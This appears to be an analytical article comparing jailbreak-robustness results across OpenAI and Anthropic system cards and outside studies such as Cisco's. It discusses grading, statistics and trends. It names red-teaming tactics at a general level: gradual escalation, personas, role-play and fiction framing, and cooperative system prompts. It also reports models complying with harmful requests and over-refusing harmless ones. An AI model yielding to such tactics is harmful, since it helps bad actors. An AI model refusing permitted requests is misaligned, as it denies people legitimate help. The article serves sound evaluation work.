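| Category | GPT-5 Thinking | o3 | GPT-5 main | GPT-4o |
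|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.934 | 0.937 |
| Violence | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| Sexual content | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 0.961 |

OpenAI describes GPT-5 Thinking as generally on par with o3, its previous reasoning model, and GPT-5 main, the fast model, as close to parity with GPT-4o. GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than o3 in all four categories. Its failure rate for non-violent crime was 0.5%, compared with 1.5% for o3. But at rates this low, a few replies can account for the whole difference, and OpenAI gave no confidence intervals for these scores. GPT-5 main scored slightly lower than GPT-4o in three categories and slightly higher in one.

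OpenAI had trained o3 mainly to refuse, and GPT-5 was the first of these models it trained for safe completions. OpenAI found that the new method made answers to dual-use requests safer. But the jailbreak test could show little improvement over o3, which had failed no more than 1.5% of the jailbreaks in any category. OpenAI was already using multiturn conversations to test how its models handled disallowed requests in ordinary use, but it had not yet used them to test jailbreaks.

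By the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, OpenAI was using a filtered version of the test. OpenAI had removed every example on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, were consistently safe, because the full set was "highly saturated". Filtering like this spreads the scores out. Suppose one model fails 10 prompts out of 1,000 and another fails 30, for scores of 0.99 and 0.97. If we remove 800 prompts that every model passes, 200 remain and the scores become 0.95 and 0.85. The second model still fails three times as often, but the gap in scores has grown from 0.02 to 0.10.

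Scores from before and after the filtering therefore aren't comparable. GPT-5 main scored between 0.934 and 0.978 in August, and an October version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.850 on the filtered test. The harder prompts could account for the whole drop, so it doesn't show that the fast model had become easier to jailbreak.

The comparisons within the GPT-5.2 card are more informative.

| Line | Earlier version | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
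|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 0.850 (GPT-5, October version) | 0.976 | 0.878 |
| Thinking | not given | 0.959 | 0.975 |

The Thinking model's failure rate fell from 4.1% to 2.5%, while the Instant model's rose from 2.4% to 12.2%. OpenAI found grader errors, but some cases in the "illicit" category, which covers help with crime, also appeared to show a real regression. The company planned to look into this for future updates.

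OpenAI doesn't say how many of the recorded failures were grader errors. Even if half of GPT-5.2 Instant's failures were false alarms and none of GPT-5.1 Instant's were, the failure rate would still have risen from 2.4% to 6.1%. On disallowed requests without the added jailbreaks, the Instant model's score in the illicit category also fell, from 0.853 to 0.827, while the Thinking model's rose from 0.856 to 0.953. This evidence is only partly independent, because the same policy graders scored both tests and could have made the same mistake in each.

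The GPT-5.2 results are also a reason not to assume that a reasoning model will be harder to jailbreak. OpenAI expects reasoning to help its models follow safety policies, but GPT-5.1 Thinking scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant. With GPT-5.2, Thinking scored higher than Instant.

### The first multiturn results

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) introduced the multiturn test, which replaced an earlier test based on StrongREJECT. Its attackers, derived from red-teaming exercises, could probe the model, adapt to its replies and escalate over a conversation. The new test reports the worst-case defender success rate instead of an average over individual replies.

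OpenAI tested three Thinking models and reports a large improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and a smaller one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. In the December card, GPT-5.1 scored 0.959 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.975 on the filtered test, so what OpenAI calls a large improvement on the new test was a gap of less than two points on the old one. The multiturn attacks may have exposed weaknesses in GPT-5.1 that the old jailbreaks did not reach. The worst-case measure could also have widened the gap, since small differences per attempt grow with the number of attempts.

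GPT-5.2 Thinking's gain is in one respect more reliable evidence than the gains of later models, because OpenAI is less likely to have chosen between versions of GPT-5.2 by their scores on the multiturn test. It released GPT-5.2 about three months before it published the test, which it says it adopted ahead of the GPT-5.4 launch. It could still have used material from the same red-teaming exercises in training, and it doesn't say in the card whether the attackers were held out. OpenAI does say that the attacks in the card's prompt injection tests came from the same data as the training attacks, so those scores don't show how well a model would handle new attacks.

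In the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes the multiturn test in the same words and plots the result, but does not say whether GPT-5.5 did better or worse than GPT-5.4. On disallowed requests without jailbreaks, it describes the two models as on par.

One score from that part of the card shows why an unexplained change needs checking. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies permit such translations, so the model's responses did not violate them. OpenAI offers no similar analysis of individual failures for any of its multiturn results.

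### GPT-5.5 Instant scores lower than its predecessor

GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI released in May 2026, did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on the multiturn test. OpenAI asked readers to treat the results, "including the regression from GPT-5.3-Instant", as directional rather than definitive. It was still changing the structure of the evaluation and expected the comparison between models to shift as it improved both the test and the models.

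"Directional" is an odd word for this caveat, because the direction of the result is the unwelcome part. The word most naturally suggests that OpenAI considers the sign of the change informative and its size unreliable, but the sign is also uncertain if a better test could change how the models compare. The card's other caveat is that results vary more at high attacker budgets.

Unlike in December, OpenAI suggests no particular cause for the regression, and the model's other scores don't show an obvious one. On challenging requests without a live attacker, GPT-5.5 Instant scored slightly higher than GPT-5.3 Instant for violent crime (0.934 compared with 0.925) and non-violent crime (0.957 compared with 0.927). It did significantly worse in only two categories, gore and sexual content. If the multiturn attacks mostly sought help with crime, as the harm-based scoring suggests, the model had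 become easier to talk into giving such help, a change that a test without an attacker would have missed.

OpenAI reports a significance test for the fixed requests but describes none for the multiturn regression. For the fixed requests, it used McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which two models got different results. If GPT-5.3 passed many more of these than GPT-5.5 did, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This works because both models receive identical prompts. In an adaptive test, the conversations diverge after the first reply, so a tester would have to pair the models' results by harmful goal instead.

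GPT-5.5 Instant was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as having High capability in biology and cybersecurity, a category in its risk framework that requires additional safeguards. OpenAI released it with more protection around the model than earlier Instant models had. The finished product may therefore have been harder to jailbreak in those subjects than the previous one, even though the model itself scored lower.

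The May card also describes the scoring differently. In March and April, OpenAI said it gave worse scores to responses that did not comply with its safety policies. From May, it said it gave worse scores to responses that meaningfully facilitated harm. OpenAI doesn't explain whether it changed the grader or only the description, so the April and May curves may not measure the same thing.

### GPT-5.6 and a clearer description of the test

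The GPT-5.6 card of July 2026 is clearer than earlier cards about what the multiturn test covers. The GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cards defined jailbreaks as prompts that circumvent "safety guardrails", which could include classifiers. The GPT-5.6 card defines them as prompts that circumvent the model's refusal training, and explains that OpenAI attacked the model directly, "without the full set of safeguards" used in production.

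OpenAI does not state in any of the earlier jailbreak sections that production safeguards were off. They probably were, because OpenAI says in the GPT-5.5 Instant card that it runs its disallowed-content evaluations without system-level safeguards. The July phrase is also slightly ambiguous, since a test without the full set of safeguards could still include some of them. In September, OpenAI removed the ambiguity by describing the test as run without the safeguards it uses in production.

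OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol performed comparably to recent predecessors, and similarly to GPT-5.5 Thinking in particular. GPT-5.5's own card included no verdict, but if both of these comparisons hold, GPT-5.5 was probably not far from GPT-5.4 on the July version of the test.

OpenAI repeated most of its May caveats and again mentioned "regressions when compared to previous models" without identifying them. The phrase may refer to parts of Sol's curve or to one of the two smaller models, Terra and Luna. It may also refer to nothing new, since the passage closely follows the one in the GPT-5.5 Instant card. OpenAI's written assessment covers only Sol.

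Sol resisted multiturn attacks about as well as GPT-5.5 overall, but it refused far fewer harmless biology prompts. Its score for avoiding over-refusal rose from 0.917 to 0.989, meaning that the share of harmless prompts it refused fell from 8.3% to 1.1%. Its safety score on dual-use prompts slipped from 0.926 to 0.911. Refusing fewer harmless prompts while resisting attacks about as well is a better result than the jailbreak score alone suggests, although the biology and multiturn tests use different prompts and the multiturn test may include few biology questions.

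Simulated use gave similar results. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and graded both models' replies for disallowed content. It predicted about the same number of violations for Sol as for GPT-5.5. The only changes it considered significant were an increase in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a decrease in unsafe replies about mental health, from 0.03% to 0.02%. Very few of these users would have been attempting a jailbreak, so the simulation measures how the model behaves in ordinary public use rather than under attack.

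OpenAI's work on the safeguard layers around GPT-5.6 included more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks. A test of the model alone would reflect little of this work.

### GPT-6 Astra on fixed attacks

OpenAI reports two jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. One is a new static test, much harder than the one the company had dropped six months earlier for being too easy. Attacker models such as GPT-Red wrote the new test's prompts, which cover biology, violence and cybersecurity.

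The score is the share of attacks in which the model refused to provide unsafe assistance. Astra scored high, while GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower. OpenAI says it expected this because attackers had designed the prompts to beat earlier models. It also says the older models' scores don't represent how they perform in real use.

If a tester collects attacks that worked on an old model, that model is bound to look weak against them, and almost any different model will look better. Astra's high score still shows that it resists attacks that its predecessors did not, but the gap between the scores is a poor estimate of how much safer Astra would be against attacks not selected this way.

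OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for these scores, which it had not done for the StrongREJECT-based test. If a model refused 95% of 400 prompts, for example, chance variation in which prompts were in the set would give an interval of roughly 93% to 97%. If another model's interval on the same prompts ran from 55% to 65%, chance could not plausibly explain the difference. These intervals cover only chance, and don't allow for grader mistakes or for weaknesses that a different attacker might have found.

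Half of the prompts came from a held-out attacker, and the results on that half matter more. A model that refused all of the familiar attacker's prompts and 90% of the held-out attacker's would score 95% overall. A model that refused 95% of each would get the same score but would be the safer choice against a new attacker.

A static test is likely to become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's models outgrew the StrongREJECT-based test, and Astra's scores on the new set are high enough to leave Astra's successor little room to improve. OpenAI will probably have to replace the prompts with harder ones, which will again make scores incomparable between system cards.

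### GPT-6 Astra on multiturn attacks

The multiturn test again uses adaptive attackers from internal red-teaming exercises, but OpenAI now states that it held them out of training. Astra improved on the earlier models.

OpenAI names the worst-case measure in the earlier cards but explains the rule behind it only in the Astra card. The curve over attacker budgets shows whether a new model's advantage lasts as the budget grows or comes mostly from attackers who give up quickly. If the advantage disappears at high budgets, the new model delays persistent attackers but doesn't stop them.

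Most of the caveats from May and July are missing. OpenAI no longer calls the multiturn results directional or warns that the grader adds variance at high budgets, though it still notes that a high budget makes the test especially demanding. OpenAI said in July that it would keep improving the evaluation, so it may have fixed these problems, but the jailbreak section doesn't describe any changes. Unless it did fix them, the caveats apply to Astra's improvement as much as they did to GPT-5.5 Instant's regression, because noise can raise a score as easily as lower it.

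There are still good reasons to believe this improvement more than most others in the series. Astra did better than its predecessors on both tests, which use different kinds of attack and count failures differently, so a fault in one would not necessarily affect the other. OpenAI also held out the multiturn attackers. The result fits OpenAI's description of further investment in Astra's model layer. OpenAI credits new robustness training techniques and says the gains extend to longer interactions.

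However, OpenAI ran and graded both tests itself, and even a developer's careful internal tests can go wrong. OpenAI revised the Astra card several times in September, and one revision corrected health scores from a misconfigured evaluation, an error that readers of the first version could not have noticed. The change log up to 29 September lists no correction to the jailbreak results.

### Refusals in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna

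On 22 September, OpenAI added two less capable models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the Astra card. OpenAI compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol because that was the flagship in July, even though GPT-6 Sol is its successor by name.

The refusal tests for these models do not use an adaptive attacker. The biology prompts come from synthetic data, red-teaming and real traffic, and their scores are based on the model's own responses. The cybersecurity scores are averages of ratings from 0 (clearly disallowed behaviour) to 1 (safe behaviour). Higher scores are better throughout the table.

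| Test | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe: safe | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.946 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.985 |
| Biology, dual-use: safe | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.962 |
| Biology, harmless: not refused | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.978 | 0.964 | 0.958 |
| Cybersecurity, real chats | 0.928 | 0.983 | 0.986 | 0.970 | 0.957 | 0.951 |
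| Cybersecurity, synthetic agent tasks | 0.975 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Cybersecurity, tasks based on real use | 0.963 | 0.985 | not given | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.987 |

In biology, all three GPT-6 models are safer than the GPT-5.6 models but refuse more harmless requests. GPT-6 Sol fails 0.2% of the severe cases and refuses 3.6% of the harmless ones, compared with 5.7% and 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its over-refusal rate has more than tripled, which OpenAI calls a modest increase, but is still less than half of GPT-5.5's 8.3%. The trade-off looks worthwhile for severe requests, but part of the gain in safety may come from refusing more often in general.

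The cybersecurity results are less consistent. Astra's average rating on real chats was 0.970, down from 0.983 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two smaller GPT-6 models scored lower still. OpenAI describes the smaller models' declines as modest regressions. Astra therefore became more robust to jailbreaks overall but did slightly worse on these chats. GPT-5.5 Instant had changed in the opposite way, scoring better on difficult requests about crime but worse on the multiturn test, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

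OpenAI found GPT-6 Sol comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol in its automated tests of cyber capability and gave it the same set of production safeguards. A difference in how the two models respond is therefore more likely to come from their safety training, so a multiturn comparison between them would be especially informative. The comparison with Astra is harder to interpret because Astra is much more capable than its predecessor, which could affect both how well it recognises an attack and how much harm it could do if it complied.

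### Two lines with different records

The Thinking models and the flagships that followed them have mostly improved on the multiturn test. GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.4 did slightly better still. Results then stayed roughly flat until Astra improved on them. The Instant models have improved less consistently. GPT-5.1 Instant did much better than GPT-5 Instant on the filtered static test, but GPT-5.2 Instant lost most of that gain, and GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on the multiturn test.

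The claim that OpenAI's models have become steadily harder to jailbreak is therefore wrong for the Instant line and too simple for the other line. OpenAI's description of Astra as the "most robust frontier model to date" applies only to its most capable model, and many people use a faster one.

The curves from different cards can't be joined into a single graph. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models. Each row of the table below therefore compares results within one card. The last row covers refusal tests, not jailbreaks.

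| Release | Test | Compared with | Direction | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, August 2025 | StrongREJECT-based, fixed | o3 | Slightly higher | Both models near the maximum |
| GPT-5 main, August 2025 | StrongREJECT-based, fixed | GPT-4o | Mixed, close to parity | Differences of less than one point |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | StrongREJECT-based, filtered | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Higher (0.959 to 0.975) | Easiest examples removed |
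| GPT-5.2 Instant, December 2025 | StrongREJECT-based, filtered | GPT-5.1 Instant | Lower (0.976 to 0.878) | Partly grader error, partly an apparent real regression |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | Multiturn, adaptive | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Slightly higher | No statement on whether attackers were held out |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Multiturn, adaptive | No comparison in words | None stated | Result plotted without comment |
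| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Multiturn, adaptive | GPT-5.3 Instant | Lower | "Directional rather than definitive"; noisier at high budgets |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Multiturn, adaptive | GPT-5.5 Thinking | About the same | Same caveats as in May; covers one layer of protection |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | New static set | GPT-5.5 Thinking, GPT-5.6 Sol | Higher | Prompts designed to beat earlier models |
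| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Multiturn, held-out attackers | Earlier models | Higher | Covers one layer of protection |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September 2026 | Biology refusals | GPT-5.6 Sol | Safer on harmful requests | More refusals of harmless requests |

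## Comparisons by other developers and outside testers

Anthropic also tests its models in multiturn conversations with production safeguards off. Its scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's, but they can show whether Anthropic's models have become more robust from one generation to the next. Outside testers have compared models from several developers, though they usually have to test each model with any filters its developer has added.

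### Anthropic's simulated users

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has a section on multiturn testing, as does its card for Claude Opus 4.5. The card for Claude Opus 5 describes the method. For each test case, Anthropic's policy experts specify a simulated user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays the user. Anthropic grades each conversation against a rubric for its area of risk and reports the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

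This is a rate per conversation, so it is less strict than OpenAI's worst-case score. Anthropic warns against comparing scores across areas because their rubrics differ.

Anthropic reports results for Opus 5 on its own, without a system prompt, as a programmer would reach it through the API, and with a near-final version of the system prompt for claude.ai, the consumer product. Both sets of results exclude the real-time probes and offline monitoring that Anthropic uses in production, so the claude.ai figures do not come from a full-system evaluation.

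The table gives appropriate response rates for two areas, with Anthropic's margins of error in percentage points.

| Model | Child safety, no system prompt | Child safety, claude.ai prompt | Suicide and self-harm, no system prompt | Suicide and self-harm, claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89% (±3) | 96% (±2) | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86% (±4) | 99% (±2) | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
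| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% (±3) | 96% (±2) | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% (±5) | 96% (±3) | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 89% (±5) | not on claude.ai | 54% (±14) | not on claude.ai |

Anthropic calls Opus 5 broadly comparable to its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and these figures support that. Without a system prompt, Opus 5 scored three points lower on child safety and eight points higher on suicide and self-harm. If the margins are ordinary 95% intervals, chance could produce differences of about 5 points on child safety and 13 on suicide and self-harm.

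The last two rows indicate how noisy the scores are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the company releases models of this class in two forms that differ only in their safeguards. With production safeguards off, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 should therefore score the same. They differ by one point on child safety and four on suicide and self-harm, so a four-point gap between two generations would be very weak evidence of a real difference.

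The margins also give a rough idea of the test's size. About 100 independent conversations would give a margin of nine points around 69%, and about 50 would give a margin of 14 points around 58%. The child safety margins for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 imply a few hundred conversations. These samples are small for detecting a change between models that already behave well most of the time.

The system prompt made a much larger difference than the change of model generation. On suicide and self-harm, scores with the prompt were 21 points higher for Opus 5 and 38 points higher for Fable 5. Part of the Opus 5 difference may come from reasoning, because its claude.ai figures use only conversations with reasoning switched on, while the API figures combine reasoning on and off. The prompt also changed how the models ranked on child safety, where Opus 5 scored lowest of the five models without it and highest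 of the four with it.

Not all of these scores measure resistance to jailbreaks. Many of the faults that Anthropic's experts found in the conversations about suicide and self-harm were failures of care, such as long, roundabout replies or speculation about a diagnosis. The child safety results are more relevant to jailbreaks. Opus 5 consistently refused to help simulated users with plainly abusive aims. It was willing to accept innocent explanations, especially in multiturn conversations, but refused when the bad intent became clearer in later turns.

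Anthropic's experts found a similar weakness in several other areas. The failures were concentrated in requests framed as a mock-up, fiction or role-play. Opus 5 also explained its refusals at greater length than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic considers mostly an improvement. Occasionally the explanation included useful information. For example, when the model declined to help with a coordinated posting campaign, it gave enough detail to help the user anticipate how platforms detect one.

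Opus 5 was slightly more permissive than Opus 4.8 on single messages. It gave harmful replies to 3.66% of harmful requests, compared with 2.54% for Opus 4.8, and refused 0.09% of harmless ones, compared with 0.35%. There was no clear change in multiturn conversations. The harmless requests were all single messages, so they don't test over-refusal in long conversations.

### Successive Claude models

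Anthropic's other recent comparisons show no steady rise either. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its safety evaluations. One improvement that matters in conversations is that Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns earlier about where a request is leading. For the same release, Anthropic updated the part of its multiturn test that covers tracking and surveillance. Such updates are routine and change the scores for older models, so here too only scores within the same system card can be safely compared. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports mixed results compared with Mythos 5 across its standard safety evaluations.

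The most recent comparison is also the most mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports that the model improved on Opus 5 in multiturn conversations about biological weapons, regressed in those about surveillance and influence operations, and had comparable results on child safety and mental health. Anthropic again describes the overall results of its standard evaluations as "broadly comparable", which is fair as an average but of little use to someone worried about surveillance. OpenAI publishes one multiturn curve per model, which could hide similar differences between topics.

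Anthropic tests the full system separately for cyberattacks. An automated attacker converses with the protected model, receives feedback when the safeguards block it, and can rewind to an earlier point to try something else. An automatic check then tests whether the attacker achieved its goal inside a sealed test environment. This avoids much of the trouble with graders, because success is determined by a concrete result. Attacks on Opus 5 very rarely succeeded, and Anthropic found the model's safeguards about as effective as those of Fable 5.

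Three outside firms also attacked Opus 5's cyber safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours and completed one task, using a method that Anthropic does not expect to generalise. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none, and an automated attacker from Gray Swan failed in all 150 attempts at each task. These results are reassuring for the product, but they can't be compared with the multiturn scores above, which cover other subjects and were measured without the safeguards.

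### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with their own internal evaluations. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives Anthropic's results for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. GPT-5 was not yet available. Each company included its own models for comparison.

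Both companies worked through the public API, and each relaxed some of the safeguards outside its own models for the other's tests. OpenAI calls these "some model-external safeguards", and Bowman and colleagues describe them as safety filters attached to the API that would have interfered with the tests. The exchange was therefore close to a model-only evaluation of a rival's models, which outsiders rarely get to run. However, "some" implies that other safeguards may have stayed on, so a filter rather than the model could have stopped an attack that failed.

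OpenAI's main jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions, each in roughly 20 variations made with known single-message techniques. The published measure, Goodness@0.1, is the average harmlessness of the most harmful 10% of replies. The four reasoning models (o3, o4-mini, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4) were generally robust, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly easier to jailbreak. The two Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini.

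OpenAI then read a large selection of the failures and concluded that grader errors explained most of that last gap. The automatic grader recognised blunt refusals but often misjudged subtler ones. In one case, the user claimed to be a landlord who wanted a polite way to turn away families, old people and disabled people. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. Opus 4 ignored the discriminatory aim and listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants, which the grader marked as a failure. In another case, a user wanted free video downloads and the model recommended only legal sites, which the grader also counted as a jailbreak. Such errors affected every model's results, but they affected Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 more because those models more often redirected requests to lawful alternatives.

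Scoring only the worst replies makes this problem worse. The test produced about 1,200 replies per model, so the worst 10% is about 120. Suppose a model never gives harmful help, but the grader wrongly gives the maximum harmfulness score to 3% of its replies, or 36 of them. All 36 would land in the worst 120, and the perfect model would score 0.70. OpenAI found the mistake only because its staff read the conversations. A grader tuned to one company's style of refusal could easily misgrade that company's next generation of models too.

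The Claude models also resisted some attacks by accident, because they sometimes didn't understand requests in languages with little written material online. GPT-3.5 had the same problem with the disguised requests in Gibbs and colleagues' study.

OpenAI's results included one multiturn test, in which the user tries to persuade the model to disregard its system prompt. The test is related to jailbreaking but differs from it, because it measures whose instructions a model follows. Human red-teamers had found the conversations while testing particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed their messages unchanged to the other models. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did better than o3. OpenAI had expected this because the red-teamers had been looking for weaknesses in its own models, and it warns that the comparison is not an equal one.

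Anthropic's half of the exchange relied much more on conversation. A version of Claude Opus 4 with its refusals largely removed acted as an auditor, inventing scenarios and playing the user. Ordinary Claude Opus 4 then scored the results. The misuse scores come from about 1,000 conversations of 32 messages, 16 from each side, and 250 conversations of 80 messages. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with plainly harmful requests. Opus 4 showed many of the same failings but resisted more and usually needed a more elaborate pretext. Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

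Most of the failures in these long conversations didn't depend on their length. Bowman and colleagues report that the OpenAI models that cooperated usually did so after a simple direct request, although some cases took several retries or a flimsy excuse. The auditor also often wrote a system prompt that encouraged cooperation, which a programmer using the API can do but an ordinary ChatGPT user can't. Once a model began to help, it generally continued, as Yang and colleagues also found after successful jailbreaks in MTJ-Bench.

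In the same conversations, the judge found clearly excessive refusals in about 4% of o3's and fewer than 1% of Sonnet 4's. If the two models were about equally cautious with dangerous requests, Sonnet 4's caution obstructed legitimate users less often, at least in these deliberately extreme scenarios.

A Claude model played the attacker and another graded the conversations, which could have favoured Claude. The judge usually didn't know which model it was scoring, but it may still have preferred replies similar to its own. Bowman and colleagues say the absolute scores are not meaningful, and they offer only broad impressions. The best-supported finding is that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the easiest of the six models to misuse, because both companies found this using different methods. OpenAI used single messages and its own grader, while Anthropic used long conversations and a Claude judge,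 so the result is unlikely to come from a quirk of either test.

### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), published by the networking company Cisco in May, is the largest outside comparison of multiturn and single-turn results. It covers 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it benefits if customers believe models need outside protection.

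Each model received 2,006 single messages, for a total of 30,090. The multiturn part has 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, an average of about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. The attackers could adapt their messages to the model's replies and used five main families of tactics, including gradual escalation, personas and reframing after a refusal.

The success rate for single-turn attacks ranged from 2.19% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 64.91% against Amazon's Nova Micro. For multiturn attacks, it ranged from 7.89% against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. The models ranked quite differently on the two measures. Google's only entry, Gemini 3 Pro, did better than Nova 2 Lite on single-turn attacks, with a success rate of 18.10% compared with about 34%, but multiturn attacks succeeded against it 73.35% of the time, far more often than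 against Nova 2 Lite.

The report's subtitle refers to models that "collapse" under iterative pressure. That describes Gemini 3 Pro and Grok without reasoning, but not the eight models with multiturn rates below 17% or the three Amazon models, which all did better in conversation than on single messages.

Nova 2 Lite's multiturn rate of 7.89% is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of conversations that ended in a jailbreak. Conley and Chang count an average of about 4.8 attacks per conversation. If every conversation had that many, the share with at least one success could be anywhere from about 8%, if every attack succeeded in the conversations where any did, to about 38%, if no conversation had more than one success. It's also unclear whether an "attack" is a complete attempt. Conley and Chang describe each as an interactive attempt, but they apply the success labels to "attacker-response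 records", which sound more like single exchanges. If harmless opening messages count as failed attacks, all the multiturn rates understate how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

The study's single messages and multiturn attacks are also separate collections, sorted into different categories, so some of the change in ranking may come from differences in the requests. Several categories have little to do with dangerous help, such as attempts to extract a system prompt in the conversations and attempts to obtain profanity in the single messages. A model whose developer permits swearing would score worse on the profanity requests without being more dangerous.

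Conley and Chang used the success labels from an existing dataset without rechecking them. They ask readers to treat the rates as results under Cisco's labelling rules, not as rates of actual harm. Graders elsewhere have disagreed so much over identical replies that a difference between 11% and 13% in such a study means little, although a difference between 11% and 73% is much harder to attribute to labelling error.

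The average success rate varied by only about ten points across families of tactics, from 20.04% for Crescendo-style gradual escalation to 29.89% for personas and role-play. Within each family, success rates against the weakest and strongest models differed by about 80 to 89 points, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of tactic. Results by subject are too sparse to use for individual models, since most are based on five attacks per model.

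Turning reasoning on, with everything else in the test unchanged, reduced the multiturn attack success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.30% to 43.47% and the single-turn rate from 34.15% to 23.98%. A developer that tested its old model with reasoning off and its new one with reasoning on could therefore halve its attack success rate without improving its safety training.

Reasoning doesn't always help, though. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak scenarios from the 2025 exchange, the Claude models did better with reasoning off.

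### Generations in Cisco's results

Conley and Chang warn that their study is a snapshot of models at one moment, but it includes four pairs in which one model followed another of the same name and class. The same people tested both models in each pair with the same kinds of attack. The table gives each model's multiturn attack success rate, where lower is better.

| Earlier model | Later model | Earlier rate | Later rate |
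|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | 23.50% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.16% | 16.20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.97% | 13.36% |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | 28.87% | 7.89% |

Only the Amazon pair shows a clear improvement. The five-point rise for Claude Opus looks like a regression but could be due to chance, because attacks in the same conversation are related. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 466 attacks per model carry about as much information as 160 independent ones, and chance could account for a difference of seven or eight points. If all 466 were independent, a five-point rise would be slightly more than chance could easily produce. The two small increases are well within the noise whatever the correlation.

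The first row is the most useful because OpenAI published its own comparison of the same two generations. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI reported a slight improvement over GPT-5.2 on its multiturn test, while Cisco found GPT-5.4 slightly worse on its own multiturn test. The success rate of Cisco's single-message attacks fell from 4.74% to 2.74%, a larger drop than chance would easily explain. GPT-5.4 may therefore have improved mainly against single-message attacks.

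The two sets of results are compatible. OpenAI tested the Thinking versions against its own attackers and counted a model as failing on a goal if it failed in any attempt. Cisco counted individual attacks, used other tactics and reached the models through the API, where the amount of reasoning can differ. An improvement as small as the one OpenAI reports could easily appear on its test but not on Cisco's. Cisco's figures do rule out a large improvement that holds against every attacker and under every scoring rule.

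OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, had multiturn attack success rates of 12.18% and 12.61%, about half that of the full model. They may refuse more readily, or they may be worse at following a long attack or at producing an answer that counts as a success. Cisco's figures cover only attacks, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Indexes that mix models and systems

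The Artificial Analysis safety index combines five evaluations and gives refusals of harmful requests more weight than answers to harmless ones. It leaves out subjects on which reasonable people disagree, such as bias and political preference, and covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. This makes developers easier to compare, because their policies differ most on borderline requests.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own endpoints and runs open models on local machines without safety classifiers. It chose these conditions to imitate what a motivated attacker would face, which is reasonable, but it means that only the closed models' scores include the effect of any filters on the endpoint. If a closed model beats an open one by ten points, the cause could be better safety training, a classifier, or both.

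One of the five evaluations, AA-Safety-Adversarial, tests whether a model still refuses under common adversarial techniques. Many of these techniques work in a single message, so a high score is not evidence that a model would keep refusing over several turns. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated techniques in later versions.

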